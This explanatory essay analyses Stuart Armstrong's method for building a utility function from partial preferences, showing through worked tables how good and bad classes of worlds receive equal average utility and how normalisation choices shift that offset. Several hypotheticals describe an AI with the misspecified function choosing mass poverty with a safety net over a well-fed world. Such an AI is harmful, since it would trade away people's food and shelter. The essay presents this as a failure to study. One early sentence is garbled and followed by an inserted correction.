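# Whether a single utility function can represent conflicting human preferences over good and bad states of the world

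## What does it mean to put a person's preferences into one utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe what people want. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, have proposed building one from a person's preferences and having an AI act on it. But people seldom state their preferences as a utility function. They are more likely to hold that when everyone has enough food, water and shelter, more social connection makes the world better, and that for someone in extreme poverty it is better to live in a country with a good social safety net. Both sound right, but an AI cannot work out from them how a lonely but well-fed society compares with a destitute one that has a safety net.

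The pair of statements comes from a comment thread. In July 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a way to turn statements of this kind into a utility function in *Toy model piece #1: Partial preferences revisited*. A commenter used the two statements to object that the method would value good and bad worlds equally on average. The objection raises the more general question of how an AI should score all worlds, rich and poor together, when it has only preferences that each apply to some of them.

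### Worlds, rankings and partial preferences

In this literature, a world is a complete possible state of the universe, including its past. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* (2019) treats worlds as "universes with their whole history". So a world in which someone ran home last night is different from one in which they walked, even if the two are otherwise identical.

A utility function assigns each world a number. It represents a person's ranking if one world's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the person ranks it at least as high. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in that order represent this ranking, so the gaps between them mean nothing. Decision theorists give the gaps meaning by asking about gambles. Suppose the person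 is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam's utility is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

A utility function can represent a ranking of a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A) and complete (the person can compare any two options). Completeness is the more demanding condition. According to the encyclopedia, for example, it is doubtful that a person should have to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

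A preorder is a ranking that must be transitive but need not be complete, so it may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing one of five objects. She knows that she prefers A to the other four, and she doesn't rank B, C, D and E among themselves because her choice doesn't require it.

A partial preference is a preference within one of a person's mental models that compares worlds on one feature and leaves the rest aside. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gave the example of someone who is going to a film and would prefer to bring a person they like. The model contains the film, the person going, and whether the companion is there. Almost everything else in the universe could be different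 without affecting the preference.

Armstrong tried several formal versions of this idea. *Partial preferences and models* (March 2019) splits the description of a world into foreground variables *y*, which the person has in mind, and background variables *z*, which cover everything else. A partial preference ranks the world (*y⁺*, *z*) above the world (*y⁻*, *z*) for every *z*, where *y⁺* and *y⁻* are two particular foreground values. For someone deciding whether to run or walk home, the running and walking are foreground, while the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 probe are background. Armstrong adds that the background has to stay within a reasonable range, since Voyager 2's position would matter if the probe were about to land on the person's head.

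That caveat seems to me-free readers of the formalism like a technicality, but it bears directly on the two opening statements.

*(Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: it should read "That caveat looks like a technicality, but it bears directly on the two opening statements.")*

When someone who takes food and shelter for granted forms a preference for more social connection, that preference rests on the background assumption that their needs are met. It no longer applies in a world of extreme poverty, where that assumption is false.

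The March version could compare only two foreground values at a time, so it could not express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiling people above two and two above one. In July Armstrong redefined a partial preference as a preorder. In this example, worlds with more smiling people rank higher if they are alike in every other respect, and worlds that differ in other respects are not compared. The worlds therefore form separate chains, each ranked from worst to best.

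Partial preferences also have weights, which measure their strength relative to one another. If someone mildly prefers tea to coffee and strongly prefers not being mugged, the preference about mugging gets the larger weight. In *Toy model piece #1*, all comparisons within one partial preference count equally, and Armstrong would treat a much weaker comparison as a separate partial preference with a low weight.

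### Shifting every world, and shifting one class

A single utility number means nothing by itself. In the holiday example, one could put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would land at 4. These are the old numbers times four, plus one, and they describe the same preferences. The information is in the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. In the ice cream example from the reference article *Utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change that ratio. It also raises the expected utility of every gamble by exactly 5, because the probabilities sum to one, so the ranking of gambles stays the same.

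This freedom applies only to the function as a whole. Take four worlds, two in which everyone's needs are met and two of extreme poverty, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| World | Starting utilities | Add 5 to every world | Subtract 11 from the needs-met worlds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met, much social connection | 12 | 17 | 1 |
| Needs met, little social connection | 10 | 15 | −1 |
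| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | 0 | 5 | 0 |

All three columns are consistent with both opening statements, because social connection is an improvement where needs are met and a safety net is an improvement in poverty. Suppose an AI can either keep the well-fed, lonely world for certain or take an even gamble between the well-fed, connected world and poverty with a safety net. With the starting utilities, keeping the lonely world is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 7. Adding 5 everywhere raises these to 15 and 12, so the AI still keeps the lonely world. In the last column they are −1 and 1.5, so the AI takes the gamble and risks everyone's food and shelter. It would even choose poverty with a safety net for certain over either well-fed world.

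The offset between two classes of worlds is the amount by which all the utilities in one class move relative to those in the other. The two opening statements do not constrain it at all. Four worlds have 24 possible strict rankings, and six of them satisfy both statements. Only one of the six puts both needs-met worlds above both poverty worlds, and another puts both poverty worlds above both needs-met worlds.

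Decision theorists face a version of this problem when they compare people. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory points out that two people can rank the three holidays identically, including gambles over them, even though one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their utility functions don't show which person is which. The same problem arises within one person when no preference connects two classes of worlds.

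### What Armstrong set out to build

The July post was part of a larger project to synthesise one person's preferences, as they stand at or around a given moment, into a single utility function. Armstrong had published the research agenda for this project in June 2019. He wanted a utility function mainly because he expected it to be more stable than other ways of representing goals. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described first identifying the mental models that contain a person's partial preferences, then combining those preferences into an overall one.

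People's choices are much easier to observe than their mental models, but the reason to look at mental models is that choices alone don't show what someone wants. Armstrong had co-written a paper proving that an observer must also assume something about how rational the person is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the oddest consequence, which is that the same behaviour also fits the theory that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

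People have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment, so the agenda relies on what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that leads a person to call up a mental model and make a judgement within it. The person only has to think about the question, not answer it. Armstrong wants each intervention to be the first in its period, perhaps a week, so that the reaction stays close to the person's unedited initial one. The question may be new to the person (should a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today have human rights?), but it mustn't turn them into someone else. Nobody could put all these questions to a person, so the AI would estimate the reactions.

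Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) imagines asking someone to price a toy violin, at different times and in different words. The answers scatter around an average of about 5.5, but they also vary systematically with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. Whether to take the plain average or trust the evening answers more depends partly on the person's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences and how to combine them). In practice, an AI could ask only one or two questions before the asking changed the person's attitude to the violin.

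The two statements about poverty and social connection look like reactions to separate hypotheticals, each with its own assumed circumstances. Neither hypothetical prompts a person to compare it with the other.

Armstrong says explicitly that the method constructs a utility function, because the brain contains no finished one for the AI to find. *A theory of human values* (2019) describes some of the choices in the method as deliberate and somewhat arbitrary. Even so, Armstrong said in the interview that a synthesis is wrong, from the point of view of the person it started with, if it strongly contradicts what they would want. By that standard, a function that trades away everyone's food and shelter for a safety net would be wrong for nearly anyone.

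### Contradiction and silence

It is natural to call the two opening preferences "conflicting", but the word covers two different difficulties.

Two preferences contradict each other when they rank the same worlds in opposite ways. For example, a person would rather skip the cake when thinking about their weight, but would rather eat it when looking at it. A contradiction can also involve more than two preferences. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has A again and is 30 cents poorer. No utility function can match all of her preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

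When preferences seem to conflict, it matters whether they compare the same worlds. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* worried about someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. If a world includes its whole history, an apple today and an apple tomorrow belong to different worlds, so the two preferences may not contradict each other.

Silence means that no preference compares two classes of worlds. This is the reverse of the stamp collector's problem, because too many utility functions fit everything the person has expressed. The opening statements are an example. A world where everyone's needs are met can't also be one of extreme poverty, so the two preferences never rank the same pair of worlds and can't conflict.

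Armstrong's default for contradictory preferences is to weight them and add them up, which doesn't work where a person has no preference at all. If one preference favours A over B with weight 3 and another favours B over A with weight 1, A comes out ahead by 2. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong called human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and said that all of these except the last were relatively easy to deal with. His example was an elected leader who starts to behave like an autocrat. People could resist, as they would a tyranny, or put up with it and vote, as in a normal democracy. The case partly fits both categories, and people who have never considered it have no preference about it yet. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on how to extend concepts beyond the cases that formed them.

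The missing comparison between poverty and plenty is a milder gap than that. Both conditions are familiar, and almost anyone, if asked, would say which is worse. The encyclopedia separates gaps in a ranking by whether one can fill them. Some have a single answer that reflection or questioning would bring out, some could be filled in several ways, and some have no answer, as perhaps when a person tries to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. The person in the opening example almost certainly has a preference that the two statements leave out, so that gap is of the first kind.

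An AI that learns only from a person's choices may not be able to tell whether her preferences are inconsistent or she simply cannot compare the options. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare. She may choose at random and reverse her choice when offered the same pair again. They prove that she will then look less than fully rational to a machine that assumes she can always compare options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values where the person has no preference between the options.

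A utility function assigns a number to every world, so it ranks even worlds that the person's preferences don't compare. Whoever builds the function has to fill these gaps with a further preference or a default rule. By default, Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) gives categories the same average utility when no preference compares them.

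## Why do good and bad worlds come out equally valuable?

The equal averages come from the construction in *Toy model piece #1*, the post that drew the objection. There, Armstrong turns one partial preference into a utility function over every world, including worlds the preference doesn't mention. He has since marked this version obsolete and went on to fit all of a person's preferences together. But the fault is easiest to see in the early version, because one can work out every number by hand.

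### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose a person calls ten worlds good and ranks them from worst to best. Armstrong wanted the ten worlds to have evenly spaced utilities. He didn't want the function to put all ten above or all ten below the worlds the person hadn't mentioned.

He starts with the chains that the preorder splits the worlds into. For the preference "the more people smile, the better", each chain holds worlds that differ only in how many people smile. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other world is a chain by itself.

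Now take a chain of *n* + 1 worlds and number them from worst to best, starting at *k* = 0 and ending at *k* = *n*. The *k*-th world gets the utility

U = 2*k* − *n*.

A chain of two worlds gets utilities −1 and 1, and a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Neighbours always differ by 2. A world that the preference doesn't mention is on its own, with *n* = 0 and *k* = 0, so its utility is 0.

Every chain averages 0. The numbers from 0 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the 2*k* terms add up to *n*(*n* + 1), and subtracting *n* once for each of the *n* + 1 worlds takes away the same amount. This calculation doesn't depend on what the worlds are like, so a chain of wonderful worlds and a chain of terrible ones are both centered on 0.

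The ten good worlds get values of −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9, so five of them rank below every world the person never mentioned. These values preserve the person's order but lose the judgement that all ten worlds are good.

Something similar happens with the smiles. If any number of people in a world might be smiling, the chain for a world of three people runs from −3 to 3, and the chain for a world of a hundred runs from −100 to 100. If 40 of the hundred people smile, the utility is 80 − 100 = −20. If none of the three people smile, it is −3. The world with 40 smiles therefore scores lower than the world with none, even though the function was built from the preference that more smiles are better. This is consistent with Armstrong's preorder, which doesn't rank worlds with different populations against each other.

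For preorders that don't split into chains, Armstrong merges each circle of worlds into a single point, then assigns utilities within each group of linked worlds. These utilities must respect the ranking and still add up to 0 in each group. Armstrong keeps the steps between neighbours as even as possible by minimising the sum of the squared steps.

### Eight worlds

One example has four worlds in which everyone's needs are met, ranked by social connection, and four worlds of extreme poverty, ranked by the quality of the safety net. Each class is a chain of four, so *n* = 3.

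| *k* | Needs-met worlds | Extreme-poverty worlds | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much social connection | Good safety net | 3 |
| 2 | Some social connection | Fair safety net | 1 |
| 1 | Little social connection | Weak safety net | −1 |
| 0 | No social connection | No safety net | −3 |

The function values poverty with a good safety net as highly as the best needs-met world and more highly than the other three. Across the sixteen possible pairings of a needs-met world with a poverty world, it ranks the needs-met world higher in six, lower in six and equal in four, so it doesn't help decide whether needs-met worlds are better than poverty worlds.

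A commenter raised this objection after readers had asked why a preorder should split into chains at all. Armstrong replied that it needn't, but that sensible partial preferences would. The commenter accepted the mathematics but wrote, "I really object to calling this the 'sensible' case." As an example, the commenter gave the two statements about social connection and safety nets, which produce two separate chains with the same average. Armstrong answered by adding a third preference, which ranks extreme poverty below having all needs met.

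Armstrong used "sensible" for preferences without circles, such as the one about smiles, and he expected most real preferences to look like that. The word is reasonable in this narrow sense. But when a preference forms several separate chains, nothing in it links one chain to another. In the case Armstrong expected to be most common, the method therefore has to add a relation between good and bad worlds, and it always adds the same one.

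Changing the weights on the two preferences does not make the needs-met worlds better on average than the poverty worlds. The two statements are partial preferences, so Armstrong's method would build a function from each, give 0 to the four worlds that each one leaves out, and add the two functions. With equal weights, this produces the numbers in the table. If the person cares twice as much about social connection as about safety nets, the needs-met worlds get −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the poverty worlds keep −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both classes still average 0, because doubling an average of 0 leaves it at 0. The best needs-met world now has the highest value of all eight, but the needs-met world with no social connection has the lowest, well below poverty with no safety net. The more someone cares about social connection, the worse the method rates having needs met without it, compared with being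 destitute.

Knowing how strongly people prefer some states to others within each class does not determine how the two classes compare. The mathematician David Holmes, who also commented on Armstrong's post, shows this in *Categorial preferences and utility functions* (2019). Someone might prefer cats to dogs with strength 1 and dogs to snakes with strength 2. If these strengths add up consistently, the person prefers cats to snakes with strength 3, and the three animals have fixed positions relative to one another. But if the same person also compares two kinds of cake, and never compares a cake with an animal, nothing determines the offset between the cakes and the animals. Holmes proves that each additional unlinked group adds one free offset, so two groups leave one and twenty groups leave nineteen.

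So the person in the opening example could say exactly how much each degree of social connection and each improvement in the safety net matters, and the offset between plenty and poverty would still be undetermined. Holmes thought Armstrong's choice to centre every group at 0 was probably the best available, though he was not comfortable with it. It favours neither group, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about them, but hardly anyone knows that little about poverty and plenty.

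### When does the error change a choice?

For many decisions, a wrong offset makes no difference. Suppose an AI plans social programmes in a country where everyone's needs are met, and nothing it does could cause poverty. It only compares needs-met worlds with each other, so an offset that shifts the values of all four equally doesn't change which programme it chooses.

The AI doesn't even need to know which class the world is in. Suppose it thinks a country is equally likely to have its needs met or to be in extreme poverty, and that in either case the country is at the second-worst level, with a utility of −1. The AI can prepare a plan that adds a step of social connection if needs are met, or a plan that adds a step of safety net if they aren't. The first plan has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, and so does the second. Adding 10 to the utility of every needs-met world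 raises both plans to 5. One can reasonably ask whether a step of social connection should count as much as a step of safety net, but that depends on the weights, which the offset doesn't change.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the world ends up in the needs-met class if the AI takes a given action. Adding an offset *d* to all the needs-met worlds adds *p* × *d* to the expected utility of that action. For two actions *a* and *b*, the difference in expected utility therefore changes by

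(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) × *d*,

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the probabilities under each action. If both actions leave the probability the same, the expression is 0 and the offset cannot affect the choice. If the actions change the probability of poverty, the offset counts, and it counts in proportion to how much they change it.

Suppose the person, if asked, would place every needs-met world 10 higher than Armstrong's formula does. The current world is a needs-met world with little social connection, which has a value of −1 under the formula. The AI can adopt a policy that would plunge everyone into extreme poverty but build a good safety net, for a value of 3. It adopts the policy because the formula gives a gain of 4, as good as two steps of social connection. By the person's own standard, the world falls from 9 to 3, a loss of 6.

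The same error can also stop an AI from ending poverty. In a world of extreme poverty with a good safety net, an AI might have a way to meet everyone's needs that would leave only some social connection. The AI would reject it because the utility would fall from 3 to 1, although the person would have counted the change as a rise from 3 to 11.

Ties are nearly as bad. The best world in each class has a utility of 3, so an AI in the best needs-met world is indifferent to any risk of collapse into poverty, as long as a good safety net would be there afterwards. It would give up nothing to prevent even a certain collapse.

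The wrong offset matters more when the AI has more influence. If an action raises the risk of mass poverty by one percentage point, the offset distorts the action's value by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, a twentieth of one step of social connection, which will change few decisions except close ones. If the action raises the risk by fifty percentage points, the distortion is 5, more than two steps. An adviser with little influence over the economy could use Armstrong's function for years without anyone noticing the fault, but a system that ran the economy could do enormous harm using the same function.

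### Near-copies of one world

Holmes found a different weakness in the same formula. In his example, a person ranks four worlds, A, B, C and D, from worst to best, and separately ranks three others, X, Y and Z, from worst to best. The formula gives the first four −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the other three −2, 0 and 2. D is therefore the best world overall, with 3 against Z's 2.

Holmes then extends the chain from three worlds to five by adding X′ and X″, which differ from X only in the position of a single atom. The person has an extremely weak preference for X over X′ and for X′ over X″.

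| World | Utility at first | Utility after adding X′ and X″ |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| A | −3 | −3 |
| Z | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 2 |
| X | −2 | 0 |
| X′ | absent | −2 |
| X″ | absent | −4 |

Z has moved from 2 to 4 and overtaken D, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Holmes concluded that anyone using the method must specify the worlds carefully and divide them about equally finely everywhere.

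Under the formula, adding *m* worlds to the bottom of a chain raises both *n* and the *k* of every original world by *m*, so each original world's utility rises by 2*m* − *m* = *m*. Adding them to the top raises only *n*, so each original world's utility falls by *m*.

In the eight-world example, someone might describe the worst poverty in more detail by adding three grades of destitution below it. The poverty chain would then have seven worlds, and its four original worlds would move up from −3, −1, 1 and 3 to 0, 2, 4 and 6. Poverty with a fair safety net, at 4, would beat every needs-met world. The person has only said that poverty can be worse than first described, yet the AI would value ordinary poverty more. This makes the commenter's objection more serious, because the equal average that sounds neutral between the classes is taken over however many worlds someone happened to list.

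If the person is completely indifferent between X and its copies, Armstrong's general method merges them into one point, so the chain stays the same length. But if the person has even a very slight preference among them, each copy counts as a full step of 2, as large as the step from Y to Z.

Armstrong replied that, under his rule, much weaker comparisons belong in a separate partial preference. He would rank X″, X′ and X in one, where they get −2, 0 and 2, and give it a very low weight. Z then stays at 2 and D at 3, so their order doesn't change.

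This does protect D and Z, but it can rank the copies wrongly. Suppose the weak preference has a weight of 0.01. X gets −2 from the main preference and 0.02 from the weak one, for a total of −1.98. If the main preference doesn't include X′ and X″, they get 0 from it, and their totals are 0 and −0.02. Both copies then rank above X by almost a full step, although the only preference that compares the three ranks X highest. If the main preference instead ranks X, X′ and X″ equally, the general method merges them and gives all three −2. The totals become −1.98, −2 and −2.02, which is the right order. Armstrong's reply therefore works if someone has already identified the copies and entered them as ties.

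Holmes suggested changing the general method to divide each squared step by the strength of the preference behind it before adding them up, so that weak preferences produce small steps. Armstrong liked the idea and thought it had good properties. It shrinks the steps between X and its copies almost to nothing. But Holmes proposed keeping the method's other conditions, one of which requires the steps in a group to add up to twice the number of links. Five worlds in a line have four links, so the steps must total 8. The two weak steps add almost nothing to this total, so the two ordinary steps must be about 4 each. X and its copies get values of about −2.4, Y gets 1.6 and Z gets 5.6, so Z beats D by more than before the change.

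One could correct this by making the total depend on the strengths as well, so that the ordinary steps go back to 2. Z then gets about 2.8, and D stays narrowly ahead. With four near-copies of X, however, Z reaches about 3.1 and overtakes D again. Each copy still counts as a whole world when the method sets the average to 0, so adding copies at the bottom lowers the average, and the method raises the whole chain to compensate. In a comment on *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, Holmes described this as a shift in the chain's centre of mass.

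He also asked whether moving weak preferences into a separate partial preference only postpones the work of combining them. Armstrong agreed that it does, and relied on his default of weighting partial preferences and adding them up. He abandoned that default in *Toy model piece #5*, after finding a case where it gave two worlds the same utility even though one ranked higher in the only direct comparison between them.

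## Does a preference that ranks the classes repair the fault?

Armstrong proposed the third preference, which ranks extreme poverty below having all needs met, and reminded the commenter that each partial preference is only part of a person's total utility. This is fair, because an AI given only someone's views on social connection and safety nets has very little information about that person.

Armstrong gave no numbers for this reply, but the general method in *Toy model piece #1* can be used to calculate them. The third preference ranks each of the four needs-met worlds above each of the four poverty worlds. Setting the difference in all sixteen pairs to 2 and the average to 0 gives every needs-met world a utility of 1 and every poverty world a utility of −1. If the third preference has weight *w*, and the preferences about social connection and safety nets each keep a weight of 1, the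 third preference adds *w* to the utility of each needs-met world and subtracts *w* from that of each poverty world. The offset between the classes is therefore 2*w*.

| World | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met, much social connection | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Needs met, some social connection | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Needs met, little social connection | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
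| Needs met, no social connection | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Extreme poverty, fair safety net | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Extreme poverty, weak safety net | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −3 | −4 | −6 | −7 |

The commenter objected to the averages, and any positive weight resolves that objection. With *w* = 1, the needs-met worlds average 1 and the poverty worlds average −1. But an AI chooses between particular worlds, and with *w* = 1 it still values poverty with a good safety net (2) above a needs-met world with little social connection (0). It would therefore adopt the policy that puts everyone into poverty and builds them a good safety net. It rejects that policy only if *w* is above 2.

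A stricter standard is full separation, where every needs-met world scores higher than every poverty world. The worst needs-met world has a utility of *w* − 3 and the best poverty world has 3 − *w*, so full separation requires *w* to be greater than 3.

Even full separation only settles choices between outcomes that are certain. Suppose an AI can leave a needs-met society with little social connection as it is, or try a reform. If the reform works, the society gets much social connection, but if it fails, which has probability *p*, everyone ends up in extreme poverty with a good safety net. The reform has an expected utility of 3 + *w* − 2*wp*, and leaving things alone has a utility of *w* − 1, so the AI tries the reform whenever *p* is below 2/*w*. With *w* = 4 the classes are fully separated, and the AI still accepts any risk of mass poverty below 50%. For it to refuse a risk of 1%, *w*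 would have to be above 200.

### How large is a weight of 3?

Whether it does depends on the scale of the other preferences. Under the chain formula, if each class had a hundred worlds, *w* would have to exceed 99 to separate the classes fully. Listing more worlds doesn't make anyone care less about poverty, so it makes sense to normalise the utility functions before adding them.

Armstrong's favourite method at the time was mean-max normalisation, which divides each utility function by the difference between its highest utility and its average utility over all worlds. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* interprets this difference as the amount of utility an agent that didn't know its own utility function would give up to learn it. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to choose at random and could expect only the average.

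In the eight-world example, the functions for social connection and safety nets both have an average of 0 and a maximum of 3. Dividing by 3 makes each chain run from −1 to 1. The class-ranking function has an average of 0 and a maximum of 1, so it stays the same. Full separation now requires *w* above 1. If all three preferences have equal weight, the worst needs-met world and the best poverty world tie at 0.

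The tie depends on the classes having equal numbers of worlds. Let *b* be the share of worlds that are bad. The class-ranking function gives 1 to good worlds and −1 to bad ones, so its average is 1 − 2*b* and its maximum is 2*b* above the average. Dividing by 2*b* changes the gap between the classes from 2 to 1/*b*. Full separation needs a gap of more than 2, because the worst good world is 1 below the middle of its class and the best bad world is 1 above the middle of its class. So *w*/*b* must be more than 2, which means *w* must be more than 2*b*.

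Adding the three grades of destitution from the earlier example makes seven of the eleven worlds bad, so *w* has to exceed 14/11, or about 1.27. With equal weights, the best poverty world no longer ties with the worst needs-met world but beats it by 0.43. Adding three grades of plenty instead would lower the threshold to 8/11, or about 0.73. The more bad worlds someone lists, the weaker their preference against bad worlds becomes. Because *b* is always less than 1, though, a weight of 2 is always enough for two chains of weight 1.

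That ceiling rises as the person's other preferences increase in number. Suppose the person has ten preferences about needs-met worlds and ten about poverty worlds, all with weight 1. A needs-met world could be the worst of its class on all ten counts, and a poverty world the best of its class on all ten. If the classes are equally large, *w* would then have to be above 10. Armstrong was right that the three preferences are only part of the total, but the rest can also make the repair harder.

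### Armstrong's own test

Armstrong's *Toy model piece #3*, from August 2019, involves the same arithmetic. The worlds in that model differ in how many of 100 people smile, from 0 to 100, and in whether they contain chocolate or art, which makes 202 worlds. If the AI does nothing, 45 people smile in a world with art. Armstrong counts the eleven art worlds with 40 to 50 smiling people as close to this one, and the other 191 worlds as distant.

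One partial preference ranks the close worlds by number of smiles, with more being better. After mean-max normalisation, the close worlds score from −1 at 40 smiles to 1 at 50, rising by 0.2 per smile, and every distant world scores 0. Five close worlds therefore rank below all the distant ones. The present world also scores 0, so the AI would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and moving to any of the 191 distant worlds.

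Armstrong then adds a preference that ranks close worlds above distant ones. It follows a rule he had proposed in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, which automatically penalizes situations so unlike ours that the concepts behind a strong preference no longer relate to each other as people expect. One of his examples is a race of willing slaves, where the concepts are "willing" and "slave".

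Before normalisation, the second preference gives close worlds 1 and distant worlds −1. Nearly all the worlds are distant, so the average is about −0.89, which is 382/202 (about 1.89) below the maximum. Normalisation divides by this difference, shrinking the gap between close and distant worlds from 2 to 202/191, or about 1.058. Armstrong shifts the values so that close worlds get 1 and distant worlds get −11/191, which does not change the choices.

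Adding the two functions with equal weights gives the close world with 40 smiles a total of 1 − 1 = 0, while every distant world has a total of −11/191, or about −0.058. So the repair works, but by a margin worth less than a third of a smile. Armstrong called it "a close-run thing". The second preference needs a weight of at least 191/202, or about 0.95, for the repair to work. At 0.9, the close world with 40 smiles would fall below every distant world.

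The poverty example is a harder case than this one, because in Armstrong's model nobody has preferences among the distant worlds. If the person also had a preference of equal weight that ranked the distant worlds in chains, the best of them would rise to about 0.94 and rank above five of the eleven close worlds.

Armstrong concluded that the penalty needs some care and perhaps a different normalisation, because people don't really have a preference against distant worlds and the penalty is a tool of the synthesis. That reason doesn't apply to poverty, since people do think destitution is worse than having enough to eat.

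### Would another normalisation be better?

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is about how to give different people, or different moral theories, an equal say in a decision. It argues against mean-max because mean-max treats a function and its inversion differently. A function that makes a few options terrible and the rest about equal ends up with a wider spread than its inversion, which makes a few options wonderful. The objection also applies here, because a class ranking can be of either kind. A class-ranking preference of weight 1 creates an offset of 10 when one world in ten is bad, but only about 1.1 when nine in ten are bad.

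In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five normalisation methods and finds that only min-max normalisation is unaffected by adding an exact copy of an option. This method divides a utility function by the difference between its values for the best and worst options. He calls it the dumbest of the five and is surprised by how well it does.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject min-max because it gives too much influence to functions with only two levels. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is always absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Min-max makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she has to tell the truth.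 They prefer variance normalisation, which divides by a measure of how far all the options spread around the average.

A class-ranking preference has exactly two levels, so their objection to min-max is also an objection to giving such a preference as much influence as min-max does. Under variance normalisation, fully separating the classes in the eight-world example requires *w* above 1.90. With equal weights, poverty with a good safety net ranks above the needs-met worlds with little or no social connection.

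In September 2019 Armstrong proposed a replacement for mean-max in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. He had come to doubt the random choice that mean-max uses as its baseline, partly because adding a copy of an option changes it. His new baseline picks one of the utility functions at random and lets it decide. Each function is then divided by the difference between its best outcome and what it can expect from this lottery. In the eight-world example the new method leaves the equal-weight tie in place, but the number of worlds in each class stops mattering. (This assumes that the class-ranking function, when it gets to decide, picks at random among the needs-met worlds, since it rates them all equally.)

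Armstrong's posts don't apply these methods to the poverty example. The thresholds below follow from the methods' definitions, with a weight of 1 on each of the preferences about social connection and safety nets.

| Normalisation | *w* needed with eight worlds | *w* needed after adding three grades of destitution |
|---|---|---|
| None (chain formula only) | above 3 | above 4.5 |
| Mean-max | above 1 | above 1.27 |
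| Min-max | above 1 | above 1 |
| Random choice of function | above 1 | above 1 |
| Variance | above 1.90 | above 1.97 |

So saying that someone cares equally about avoiding poverty and about social connection means little until somebody has chosen a normalisation, and the person's rankings don't determine that choice. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) reaches a similar result about adding up the preferences of different people. If only their rankings are known, several common scales may fit, each with its own unit, and giving everyone's utilities an equal range is one special case.

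It is probably better to ask people about the trade-off itself, because their answer would be more informative than the bare statement that poverty is worse. Armstrong's research agenda allows for this, since it suggests that normalisation could draw on mental models in which a person trades one preference against another. The earlier gamble could serve as the question. If someone would accept at most a 1% risk of mass poverty to go from little social connection to much, their *w* is 200 on the scale of the chain formula, and no further normalisation is needed.

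### Should every good world beat every bad one?

Full separation seems a more reasonable goal when the classes are extreme poverty and plenty than when they meet at a boundary. Taken literally, "everyone's needs are met" is false if a single person lacks clean water. If someone sorts every possible world by that test and insists on full separation, a flourishing world with one thirsty person ranks below a world in which everyone has food, water and sleep but no social connection. An AI with that utility function would give up all social connection to get clean water to the last person. Armstrong's wording avoids this problem because it compares having all needs met with extreme poverty and leaves out the worlds in between.

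Large weights also cause problems. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong said that the most obvious route to a disastrous synthesis is to prioritise some preferences too much over others. With *w* = 200, the AI refuses to gamble with mass poverty, as most people would want. But it would also remove all social connection from a society whose needs are met to lower the risk of poverty from roughly 1.5% to zero, and most people would probably want it to look for another way.

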